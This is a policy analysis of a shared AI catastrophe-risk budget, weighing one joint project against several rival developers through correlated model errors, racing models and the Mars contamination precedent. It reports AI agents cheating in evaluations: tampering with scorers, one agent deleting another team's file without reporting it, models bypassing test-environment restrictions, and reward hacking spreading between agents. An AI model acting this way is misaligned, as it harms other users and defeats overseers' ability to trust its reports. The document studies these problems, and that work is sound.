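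About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the common faults that the researchers first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. Several students made the same subtle mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The student with the most experience of this type of software made some of the same errors. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes there whoever they are.

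Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students and got a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original specification to five coding systems that used 23 models between them. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the trial cases. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs had the same error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

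Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One program had failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and voting removed most of its errors because the other programs didn't share them. But some groups of three still failed 419 times because at least two members had the common fault. For AI developers, this suggests that a rival's system could catch one company's unusual mistake but would often miss a mistake that the whole industry makes.

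Combining answers from different models helps somewhat more than asking one model several times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. When five programs voted, they achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed if they came from different models, and 24% if they came from one. But the single-model groups were right more often overall, 94% of the time compared with 91%, because reliability depends on how good the programs are as well as how much they differ. A joint project with excellent but similar teams might therefore do better than a varied set of weaker rivals.

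Models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. After allowing for the models' accuracy and other features in the data, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other.

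More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models. They worried about developers using one model to check another, because a checker with the same blind spots will miss the errors that matter most. If the trend has continued, the errors of today's frontier companies' models differ less than these older studies suggest.

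In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will surprise the others too. All three models are also well behind the current frontier. Still, they came from different companies, and consulting all three gave Spiro little more information than consulting one.

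### Similar mistakes, different rates of misbehaviour

Measures of safety show larger differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

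OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact rates are uncertain because the test has only 25 scenarios. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain a gap between 1% and 60%.

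Which company built a model only partly explains how often it cheats. Rates for Google's models run from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8%, almost the full range of the tracker, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A regulator that set one risk estimate per company would miss these differences, and would do better to count each model against the budget separately.

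A difference in failure rates doesn't show that failures are independent. If a careful model cheats in one scenario and a careless one cheats in that scenario and fifteen others, their rates are far apart, but the careless model shares the careful model's only failure. Gray Swan's figures help a regulator estimate each project's own risk *p* in the common-cause formula, but they are little help in estimating the shared fraction β.

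Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute give a hint about β. The institute tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, and among the models it lists first, these range from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed the restrictions of their test environment. The institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. The two companies therefore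 seem to share a weakness, though it takes a different form in each company's models.

The more similar projects are, the less each additional one adds to the total risk, but also the less it adds to the chance of a discovery. To illustrate how these effects balance, suppose four projects each have a 30% chance of an important discovery and a 0.25% risk of catastrophe. "80% similar" means that in 80% of cases all four have the same outcome, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. The table shows what the second, third and fourth projects add to the first.

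| How alike the four projects are | Added chance of a discovery (percentage points) | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in discoveries and failures | 46 | 0.75 |
| 80% similar in both | 9 | 0.15 |
| Discoveries 20% similar, failures 80% similar | 37 | 0.15 |
| Discoveries 80% similar, failures 20% similar | 9 | 0.60 |

If projects are as alike in their discoveries as in their failures, similarity reduces the benefit and the risk of extra projects by the same proportion, so the benefit per unit of risk stays the same. It changes only if the projects are more alike in one than in the other. In the third row, extra projects add about sixteen times as much chance of discovery per unit of added risk as in the fourth.

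The available evidence leans slightly towards the fourth row, the one that counts against separate developers. Their models make similar mistakes in programming, general knowledge and forecasting, though their misbehaviour differs in frequency and form. But test answers are an imperfect guide to research, because two companies whose models fail the same exam questions may still be investigating different ways to make AI safe. Nobody has measured how much their research programmes overlap.

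Similarity in catastrophic failures is even harder to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot show that programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. A regulator would have the same problem with AI catastrophes because it can't observe many of them. It can study smaller failures, such as cheating, but would have to assume that the large ones follow a similar pattern.

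### Diverse teams inside one project

A joint project could try to get the benefits of diversity by setting up competing teams. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did this on a large scale, pursuing several ways of enriching uranium as well as producing plutonium in reactors. At Los Alamos, a small group worked on implosion, which squeezes a bomb's core with explosives, while most of the effort went into a simpler gun design. When measurements in 1944 showed that the gun design wouldn't work with plutonium, the laboratory reorganised itself around implosion.

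Teams inside a joint project use less of the risk budget than separate companies only if they stop before the dangerous stage. Four teams that each train a full-size model use as much of the budget as four companies doing the same. Limiting parallel work to Nelson's early stages would avoid this. Suppose a small trial of a new approach carries a 0.01% risk and a full training run 0.4%. A joint project could try ten approaches on a small scale and fully train only the most promising, for a total risk of about 0.5%. Three rivals that divided the ten trials among themselves and then each fully trained a favourite would need 1.3%, which is over the budget.

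The saving depends on whether small trials predict the results of full runs. If each approach has an independent 30% chance of working and the trials identify the ones that work, the joint project succeeds 97% of the time with one full run. If the trials have no predictive value, it succeeds 30% of the time, and two full runs of different approaches would raise that to 51%. The joint project could do both runs itself within the budget, using 0.9%. In principle, it can copy any mixture of approaches that rivals would have chosen and leave out the duplicates.

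A joint project would need to make a deliberate effort to keep its teams different. Having them work separately would not be enough, since the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did so and still made the same mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the instructions to a model had almost no effect on which tests its programs failed, while changing the model had a clear effect. A project that relied on a single model for its research might therefore have to train or license others to get much variety, and training them would add back some of the risk that merging had avoided.

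Sharing work can also spread bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A joint project whose agents all used one shared record could spread one team's fault to every team. It would need to keep the teams' working records separate, and so give up some of the speed that pooling was supposed to bring. Rival companies get this separation without planning it, at least until they publish or copy one another's methods.

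Forethought points out that teams within one organisation may also race each other. A large central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and critics of centralising argue that a monopoly would be managed worse than the best of several rivals. Progress in AI depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to fund and how to find faults in a training run, so a well-run company could overtake a badly run project that had far more computing power.

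Chance alone gives this objection some force. If management quality is normally distributed across organisations, the best of four will on average be about one standard deviation better than a typical one. A joint project with typical management would lag behind that leader, unless its founders could identify the best-run company in advance and put its managers in charge.

But an industry gains from having one excellent company only if that company can grow. In an ordinary market, it grows by drawing customers and investors from its rivals. If a regulator gives four developers fixed and equal shares of the risk budget, the best-managed one can use only a quarter of it, and the average quality of work done with the budget is no better than that of a typical developer. Fixed shares would keep the duplication that comes with competition but lose much of the shift of resources towards better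 developers. To restore that shift, the regulator would have to let developers trade shares, or reassign shares to those that had used theirs well.

A joint project's overseers would have trouble even recognising poor management, because they would have no similar organisation to compare the project with. Competition within the project could partly solve this. The Atomic Energy Commission could compare two warhead proposals only after Livermore was set up as a second laboratory alongside Los Alamos.

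## Racing under a shared limit

Rivalry helps overseers see which developers are well run, but it also gives developers a reason to race, which means cutting safety work or time to stay ahead. A binding budget forbids them to race past its limit, though they may still want to. A race with no limit is the simplest case for seeing how strong that desire could be.

### A race without a limit

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

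Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as the most capable possible team has over the least capable. If two teams don't know how capable either of them is and choose the same level of safety, each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by one percentage point, it becomes one point more likely to win. Winning instead of its rival is worth *s* × *e* to that team, where *s* is the chance that the AI works and *e* is how much the team prefers its own success to its rival's. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway.

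A team therefore gains *se* and loses ½ for each unit of safety it gives up. If *e* is 1, each team benefits on balance from cutting safety until *s* has fallen to 0.5. That point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

With *n* teams, the loss is 1/*n* instead of ½, because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins. Each team therefore chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more, and the risk of disaster is:

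risk = 1 − μ/(*en*)

Four teams with an enmity of 1 face a 75% risk. Halving their enmity reduces the risk to 50%, and so does doubling μ, which makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting.

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. The second team can overtake it only by cutting safety below the leader's by more than the lead, so the leader lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. That level of safety equals the lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

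The table gives the risk of disaster from the model's formulas when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| Four teams, *e* = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

In every row, ignorance is the safest condition and four teams are more dangerous than two. In other settings, though, adding teams can lower the risk. If μ is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with four. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

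The model is useful mainly for showing what makes a race worse. Its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure the enmity between OpenAI and Google on a scale from 0 to 1.

It also differs from the sum formula for separate projects in that only the winner builds its AI. Extra teams therefore add danger by making the winner more careless, not by adding systems that might fail. If all four teams in the bottom row built their systems, each with an independent 75% risk, disaster would be almost certain (99.6%). Real developers all build their systems, so extra developers add danger in both ways.

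The model's assumptions also favour a joint project. Finishing sooner has no value in the model except to beat a rival, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. In practice, the governments behind a joint project might be impatient for a cure or a weapon, and its managers might want to see results before they retire.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) change two assumptions of the original model that they consider extreme. In that model, the team with the higher score wins, however small the difference. Their version has two competitors and includes luck, so a team that is slightly behind still has a good chance of winning. For most values of the model's other settings, the race becomes less dangerous as luck matters more, because cutting corners on safety does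 less to improve a team's chance of winning.

Luck also changes how information about competitors' capabilities affects a race. Competitors who learn that they are far apart tend to relax, while those who learn that they are close race harder. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information holds when small leads are decisive. Emery and colleagues find that when small leads aren't decisive, publishing everyone's capabilities is often safer than having each competitor know only its own. A regulator running a risk budget would learn a lot about every developer's models and would have to decide how much to publish. It would have more reason to keep this information secret if a lead of a few weeks could win most of the market.

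The other change is that a loser's AI can also do harm. The race becomes more dangerous as more of the total risk depends on the loser's safety, because losers tend to be weaker competitors, who take fewer precautions, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. A global budget is closer to this case, since it counts every developer's risk. Giving each developer its own share would discourage it from relying on others, provided it lost something when it exceeded that share.

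### What developers would do with their shares

A risk limit can be added to the original model. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 must each choose a safety of at least 0.99, the total risk is 1%, because only the winner builds. Each team's expected payoff is 0.495, almost twice the 0.25 it gets in the race without a limit, so both teams should welcome the limit.

But a team that could break the limit unnoticed would do best to cut its safety to about 0.81. It would then win about two-thirds of the time and raise its payoff to 0.54, while the total risk rose to 13%. The team that kept to the limit would get 0.33, and could raise that to 0.40 by making the same cut. A developer that expects others to exceed their shares therefore has a reason to exceed its own, even if it would prefer everyone to comply.

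In this example, an expected penalty of a little over 4% of the value of a successful project would remove the temptation to cheat. If the regulator caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty itself would have to be ten times as large. The penalty needed would therefore depend on how well the regulator could check what each developer spends.

A developer can also take more risk than its share allows, without lying and while staying within its limit on paper, by choosing a low estimate of its risk. Suppose each of its training runs actually carries a 0.2% risk, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the developer has a 0.25% share and uses the lowest figure, it can do two runs instead of one, which carry a total risk of about 0.4%. If all four developers do this, the total is about 1.6%. The managers of a joint project would also like low estimates, but they wouldn't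 lose customers to a rival that used lower ones.

Even developers that estimate their risk honestly may use their shares too early. The first company to offer a new ability attracts customers, investors and staff, and it would lose much of that reward by arriving second. Waiting would make the same work less dangerous, because safety research would have advanced. If a training run carries a 0.2% risk today and 0.1% after that research has halved the danger, a developer with a 0.25% share can do one run now or two later. If four developers race, they do four runs in total instead of eight. The total risk stays below 1% either way, but this kind of racing reduces the benefit.

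Developers would hurry even more if they drew on a common risk budget instead of separate shares, because rivals could use whatever a patient developer left.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Several companies already have rules that let them relax their safeguards because of what a rival does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study of these rules for the research organisation GovAI, found that at least six of the 13 developers' safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk compared with competitors' models.

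Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cases where another developer has passed, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press for US regulation to reduce the total risk.

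OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction in September 2025, when it removed a line that had made its adoption of safety protocols depend on other organisations. It can still lower its security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. The references in Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks are vaguer.

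The case for these clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already use a dangerous model, a careful company that restricts its own loses business without making the world much safer. Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes reason this way in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus that many already study may add little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and an airline would be unlikely to persuade its regulator to relax its safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

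To use such a clause properly, a company has to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside. This is hard, since companies struggle to assess even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. A second unsafe model can also add risk, because more people will use it and some may combine it with the first to do things that neither model could do alone.

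Williams and colleagues warn that standards could collapse suddenly if one company's defection allowed all the others to relax. They also describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which standards slip gradually. For example, four developers might each start with a 0.25% risk, for a total of 1%, and take turns trying to match the safeguards of the riskiest rival. If each developer underestimates those safeguards and ends up 10% riskier than the rival every time, the total reaches about 2.7% after three turns each, although every developer believed it was only keeping level.

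A binding budget would have to do the opposite. If one developer used 0.4% instead of its 0.25%, the other three would have to cut back to 0.2% each to keep the total at 1%. This would penalize the careful developers and give the careless one a competitive advantage. A regulator could avoid this by deducting the excess from the offender's future allowance, but only if the offender had some left.

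### Anthropic's six-week delay

Racing models do not show whether a real company would slow down alone. In late 2026 Anthropic did so, at least slightly, by delaying pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was meant to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to projects such as alignment.

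Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it has very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling puts the median effect at two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can still run experiments and use existing models to develop better methods, which the next model can benefit from when training begins. The group estimates much longer delays from measures that slow the research itself. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work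 by about four weeks.

Even longer waits have limited effects. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. By contrast, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. All these figures come from one group's modelling, so they don't confirm one another.

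A date is also an incomplete measure for a risk budget, because a model that arrives three days later could be safer. At the rate of progress in Gan's scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety for six weeks would cut the danger by about 28%. Anthropic is diverting far less, so the reduction would be smaller, but it could still matter more than the two- or three-day delay.

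Some people doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't tell from a public announcement whether the pause delayed anything.

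The delay is compatible with the racing models, in which a leader with some room to spare can take more safety precautions. Fear can also lead a company to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own model training. Both companies slowed down without a joint project or a binding budget. But if six weeks is the longest a worried company thinks it can wait, voluntary delays won't bring total risk anywhere near 1%.

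### Competing on safety

Several developers might also compete to be safer, which is the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. Williams and colleagues list some commercial rewards for a good safety record. It may help a company win customers and partners, may give it more say in future regulation, and will limit the damage to its reputation when something goes wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that when Anthropic competes at the frontier, it leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as copy its safety practices. The harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. A company could also set a good example from second place. Amodei's own position has shifted. His first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that investing in safety is no longer enough unless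 companies also slow down.

Forethought points out that customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. They have had little help so far, because Gray Swan's tracker is new. If customers care about its results, the models that cheated in more than half of its test runs should lose business, but it is too early to know whether they will.

A binding budget could strengthen competition on safety. If a developer with a 0.25% share reduces the risk of each training run from 0.1% to 0.05%, it can do five runs instead of two. Safety research then brings in revenue directly, as long as the regulator can estimate risk accurately enough to detect the improvement.

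But the developer would also have a strong reason to keep its method secret. Companies now publish safety research partly because it makes them look responsible and they lose little by doing so. Under a budget, publishing would let rivals build more as well. In the earlier toy example, four developers needed to share about 90% of their findings to stay within 1%, so a regulator would probably have to require sharing or pay for it.

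### Slowing everyone, and racing inside one project

Governments could slow all developers without merging them. This would remove much of the penalty for being careful, because no company would fall behind by obeying a rule that also bound its rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that regulating American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to steal or distil (use their answers to train new models). Forethought thinks it is fairly feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western projects, so it expects a merger to reduce racing by less than it first appears.

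Teams inside a merged project would still race one another, but usually less intensely, judging by the racing model. With four teams, a μ of 1 and no information about capability, no team cuts safety as long as *e* is 0.25 or less, meaning that each team values another's success at least three-quarters as much as its own. Teams that share an employer and a pension plan might manage that more easily than OpenAI and Google. But the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore shows that this isn't guaranteed, and a project that rewarded only its winning team would raise *e* again.

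### States left outside the project

The comparison changes if a joint project leaves out a major power, because the project may still race against that power. The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, but it still raced against Germany. Emery and colleagues recount that Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations. Further work showed that this was very unlikely, but some of the physicists worried until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. The project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

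Forethought considers what might happen if Western countries merged their AI projects without China. Pooling their computing power could lengthen their lead, which would let them slow down later, when the dangers were greatest. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the West back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. It would also be hard to stop the Western project at the crucial moment if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China. Forethought is unsure how these effects balance, but its best guess is that racing between the West and China would intensify.

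In the racing model, this could cancel the benefit of merging. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of one another's capability have a 50% risk when μ is 1. If three of them merge to beat the fourth and enmity rises to 1, the risk is still 50% when the two remaining teams are equally matched. This is because the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, which is 2 in both cases.

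*Against racing to AGI* argues that states have weaker reasons to race than their leaders assume. It starts from the usual prisoner's dilemma, where a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. The paper lowers the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not bring lasting dominance and a rival could steal the leading model.

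With those numbers, racing only matches restraint if the other side holds back, but it is still better if the other side races (1 instead of 0). The argument therefore depends on changing what the other side does. The paper argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so believing that a race is inevitable can cause one. It proposes agreements that states can verify, with penalties severe enough to deter violations. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they were right, there is time for such an agreement.

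An excluded state is also not bound by the budget. Suppose member countries keep their own risk to 1% and an excluded state adds another 1%, for a total of about 2%. If merging the members' developers into one project frightened that state into tripling its risk, the total would rise to about 4%, even though the joint project kept to its limit. Members that expect this reaction might do better to keep several developers, or to offer the excluded state a place in the project before merging.

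## Measuring and enforcing what each project spends

A risk budget limits developers only if somebody can measure how much of it each of them uses. From 1969 to 1984, rival national space programmes worked under a shared limit on the probability of contaminating Mars. They abandoned it largely because nobody could measure that probability well.

### A one-in-a-thousand limit for Mars

Scientists worried that microbes from Earth could multiply on Mars and make it impossible to tell whether the planet had life of its own. In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, limited the probability of contaminating a planet to one in a thousand during the "period of biological exploration", which it took to be 1968 to 1988. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) explains that all spacefaring nations shared this limit,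 each receiving a fraction of it.

NASA then divided its allowance among individual missions. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* describes how a NASA official used COSPAR's estimate of how many flights could contaminate a planet to set a maximum probability of contamination for each flight project. The limit for Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, was about one in 22,000. The limit for the Viking landers of 1975 was one in 10,000 per launch, so the two launches together took up a fifth of the global allowance.

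Each mission's allocation depended on how many missions were expected to follow. Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman, whose model inspired the limit, assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters. If all 90 had received equal shares, each would have had to keep its risk below one in 90,000, which is nine times as strict as Viking's limit. Another forecast from the 1960s was for 64 flights by 2000.

To show that a mission would stay within its allocation, engineers multiplied six numbers:

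*P*c = *N*0 × *R* × *P*S × *P*I × *P*R × *P*g

Here *P*c is the probability of contamination, *N*0 is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and *R* is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive. *P*S is the chance that a microbe survives the journey, *P*I the chance that the spacecraft hits the surface, *P*R the chance that the microbe escapes from the spacecraft, and *P*g the chance that it then grows on Mars. The formula is a good approximation when the result is far below 1.

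For example, NASA allowed about 300,000 bacterial spores on a Viking lander before sterilisation. Suppose they would all survive the journey and escape. In 1970 an American scientific panel recommended a *P*g of one in 10,000, which means sterilisation could leave only one spore alive within Viking's allocation. In 1978 another panel recommended a value below one in ten billion for most of the Martian surface. With that value, the lander could fly unsterilised, because its risk would be at most 0.003%, less than a third of its allocation.

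### Why COSPAR gave up the number

Estimates of *P*g varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. The National Research Council says they had little scientific basis, and the 1978 panel "reluctantly" gave a figure because the rules required one. The spore counts were also uncertain. NASA counted the spores that grew in a laboratory dish within three days, but such methods can miss as many as 99% of the microbes in a population. That hundredfold error is small compared with the uncertainty about growth.

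Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, found a fault in the formula. It treats microbes as independent, so a thousand of them are a thousand times as dangerous as one. But the main uncertainty was about Mars. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that Mars suits every microbe from Earth, and otherwise it kills them all. The risk is then one in 10,000 whether a lander releases one microbe or a million. The formula would give 10% for a thousand microbes, a thousand times too high. This is the common-cause problem in another form. Overestimating the risk was the safer error, but sterilisation was expensive and made spacecraft less reliable.

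Rivalry caused a different problem. In *Planetary Contamination II* (1967), American scientists complained that costly American self-restraint could not reduce the probability of contamination below the level Soviet spacecraft had already created. They suggested limiting the total American contribution to some fraction of the Soviet one. For instance, if the Soviet Union had already used up the whole allowance of one in a thousand, an absolute limit would have left the United States with nothing, while a one-tenth rule would have let total risk rise to 1.1 in a thousand. (Hall dates the one-in-a-thousand figure to 1964, although COSPAR's formal decision came in 1969.) AI companies use the same reasoning when they relax their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones.

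The Americans also didn't know how much of the allowance the Soviet Union had used. The article asked for details of two Soviet missions, Zond 2 and Venus 3, especially how engineers had sterilised the spacecraft. It said the United States should allow its own engineers more freedom if the Soviet Union wouldn't provide these details. Soviet secrecy was therefore enough to weaken the American commitment, even without proof that anyone had exceeded their share.

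By 1981 the system had become hard to run. *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) reported that each new project had to negotiate its own requirements and would often ask for waivers. It also criticised the uncertain inputs and the use of predictions about later missions to set each mission's allocation. It proposed sorting missions into categories by destination and type, with fixed precautions for each. For example, a flight to a place of no biological interest would need no precautions, while a Mars lander would need clean rooms, a count of its microbes and possibly partial sterilisation. COSPAR adopted the scheme in 1984 and dropped the one-in-a-thousand limit.

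Categories are easier to enforce, but they still depend on a judgement about probability. Under later rules, a Mars lander that wasn't looking for life could carry 300,000 spores, as many as Viking had before sterilisation. If all of them could reach the surface alive, the lander would stay within Viking's allocation only if *P*g were below about one in three billion. This assumption isn't written into the rule, so people are less likely to argue about it. Categories also don't limit the total risk, since ten landers can each follow the rules and together carry up to ten times the risk of one.

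COSPAR's system had some success even though the limit didn't last. According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), COSPAR cannot compel states to follow its guidance, yet they have followed it for five decades without serious disputes. NASA has also made foreign agencies follow the guidance when they use its equipment. But COSPAR had three advantages that AI lacks. Only a few countries flew planetary missions, the United States led them, and no private company was involved in a way that raised concerns.

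### What an AI regulator would have to estimate

An AI regulator would need its own version of the Mars formula. It might multiply three probabilities: that a model has dangerous aims, that it gets past its safeguards, and that it then causes a catastrophe. Developers can test safeguards many times, but the other two factors are more like *P*g, because nobody has seen enough cases to estimate them well. If experts disagreed a hundredfold about one factor, the same training run might count as a 0.01% risk or as a 1% risk, which is the world's entire budget.

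A joint project would face the same uncertainty, so the uncertainty alone doesn't favour either structure. It becomes a bigger problem with several developers if each can choose its own values. NASA dealt with this by having one official issue the values that every flight project had to use. An AI regulator could do the same. If the regulator's figure was wrong, the estimate of total risk would be wrong too, but developers would at least compete under the same rules.

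The companies' existing safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to levels of ability, are closer to COSPAR's categories than to its original limit. If a global budget also became a set of categories, the case for a joint project would be stronger, because new developers could keep joining and total risk would rise even if every developer met the standard. A joint project could also train too many models, but a regulator would have only one organisation's plans to watch.

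### The dispute over Anthropic's factor of two

An audit of Anthropic shows how hard it is to agree on a much simpler number than the probability of catastrophe. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

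In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

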